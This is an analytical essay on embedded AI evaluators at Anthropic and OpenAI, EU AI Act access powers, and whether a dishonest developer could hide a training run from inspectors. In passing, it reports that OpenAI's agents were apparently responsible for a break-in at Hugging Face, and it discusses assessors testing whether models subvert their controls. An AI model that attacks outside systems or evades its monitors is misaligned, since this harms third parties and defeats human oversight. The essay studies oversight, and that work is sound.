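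The investigators could hardly have established in six days whether OpenAI's records were complete. They had an advantage that most auditors lack, because the victim was another company. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have hidden that a break-in had happened. But Hugging Face's records would contain little about how OpenAI had trained the agents, or whether the agents had misbehaved before without outsiders noticing.

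The incident strengthened the case for putting evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk during that period depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo Research was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but the point about timing seems right.

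### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that shut out its auditor would not be breaking the law.

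In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did, and to publish conclusions about risks without revealing commercial secrets or information that could help criminals.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question the redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic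 removed.

The ban on seeing model architecture could make it harder to check compliance with a limit on training computation. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data, so a model with 200 billion weights trained on 8.3 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. If the ban covers the number of weights, METR could not check a declared total this way and would have to work from records of chip use.

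Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

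Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their objection is reasonable because an auditor with a valuable partnership to protect has a reason to overlook an unfavorable finding.

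### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. They include time for a company to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is normal for security flaws that criminals could exploit, but it would be less suitable for an investigation of deception, since the company could use the time to prepare an explanation or remove related evidence.

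On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a specific task:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results. A second assessment will test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
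- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

The assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models. But each assessor receives only what it and OpenAI agree its task requires.

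Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff and supplies their devices. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

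OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing directly about the models that outsiders cannot test. Transluce has some protection against interference because it accepts no payment from OpenAI, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like" and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

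Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI make it hard for its evaluators to learn from staff what OpenAI does not want them to know. OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably discourage whistleblowers, and interviews are one of the few existing ways to find a project missing from the records.

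Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that it is allowed to disclose OpenAI's refusals to confirm information and explain how they limit its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or when providing it is technically infeasible.

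NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because an employee can normally talk to colleagues without first checking a list.

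### What governments can demand

The European Commission can compel access to general-purpose AI models. As adopted in 2024, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer complies with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough to show this. The Commission may demand access through a query interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

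The article does not mention entering a developer's premises. A request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline, so the developer always has notice. However, Article 101 allows fines for refusing access and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

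The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and they would work better for testing a known model than for finding a hidden one. A developer could answer the Commission's queries with a substitute model, as described in the previous section, although it would risk a fine. The Commission has no technical means of its own to check the computing total that triggers the extra duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had relied on totals that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent way to verify them or to detect an undisclosed run.

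American powers are more scattered. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. Until then, authorities can investigate after something goes wrong. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, and California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general says were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Courts can order a company to produce documents and punish it for destroying them, which no embedded evaluator can do. But lawsuits are slow, and the government must know enough about a problem to bring one.

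In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It has no legal right to insist.

### How a dishonest developer would fare

The safeguards in earlier sections depend on how much warning the developer gets, who selects the evidence, who controls the equipment and what happens if the developer obstructs the check. The table compares the main access arrangements in 2026 on these four points.

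| Arrangement | Warning | Choice of evidence | Equipment | If the developer obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Visits by invitation | One known incident; OpenAI set the time on site | Records came from OpenAI | Publicity |
| METR at Anthropic | Evaluators are already on site | METR, outside the excluded areas | Anthropic's | METR can report the limits on its work |
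| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Pilot agreed in advance | Four agreed questions; OpenAI can withhold material | Work takes place within OpenAI | Apollo Research can report what it could not assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | About three weeks from announcement to start | OpenAI decides on requests | OpenAI's | Appeal to a board committee; publicity |
| METR's new assessments at OpenAI | Agreed in advance | METR sets priorities within one training run | Access and resources by agreement | Publicity |
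| European Commission | Request with a deadline | The Commission, for models it knows about | The developer's | Fine |

The White House accord has no obvious penalty beyond embarrassment, and the embedded arrangements also rely mainly on publicity. Publicity may work well against a company that wants customers and regulators to trust it, but it would do little against a government that had ordered the concealment.

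The clearest weakness at OpenAI is the choice of evidence. OpenAI's announcement limits METR's first assessment to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged this is narrower than what METR proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour, but inspectors looking for a hidden run would want to pick at random from a complete list of jobs on all the chips. The four assessors' announced tasks cover how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them. They do not include checking how many chips OpenAI has or accounting for everything those chips computed.

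Company-supplied devices might let the company see the evaluators' tests, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this. A dishonest company could also filter what the devices display. This would be much harder at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because six evaluators with broad access to employees' everyday systems would have many chances to notice an inconsistency. To deceive them for months, the company would have to keep a forbidden project off those systems or persuade many staff to help hide it.

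METR's access at Anthropic therefore seems closest to the second level of assurance, although it includes the continuous presence that Brundage and colleagues expect at the third. Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to the first, despite taking place on site. Neither could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations on separate machines. Developers could make the evaluators' work more robust with little effort by giving them daily hashes of the job records from every declared chip.
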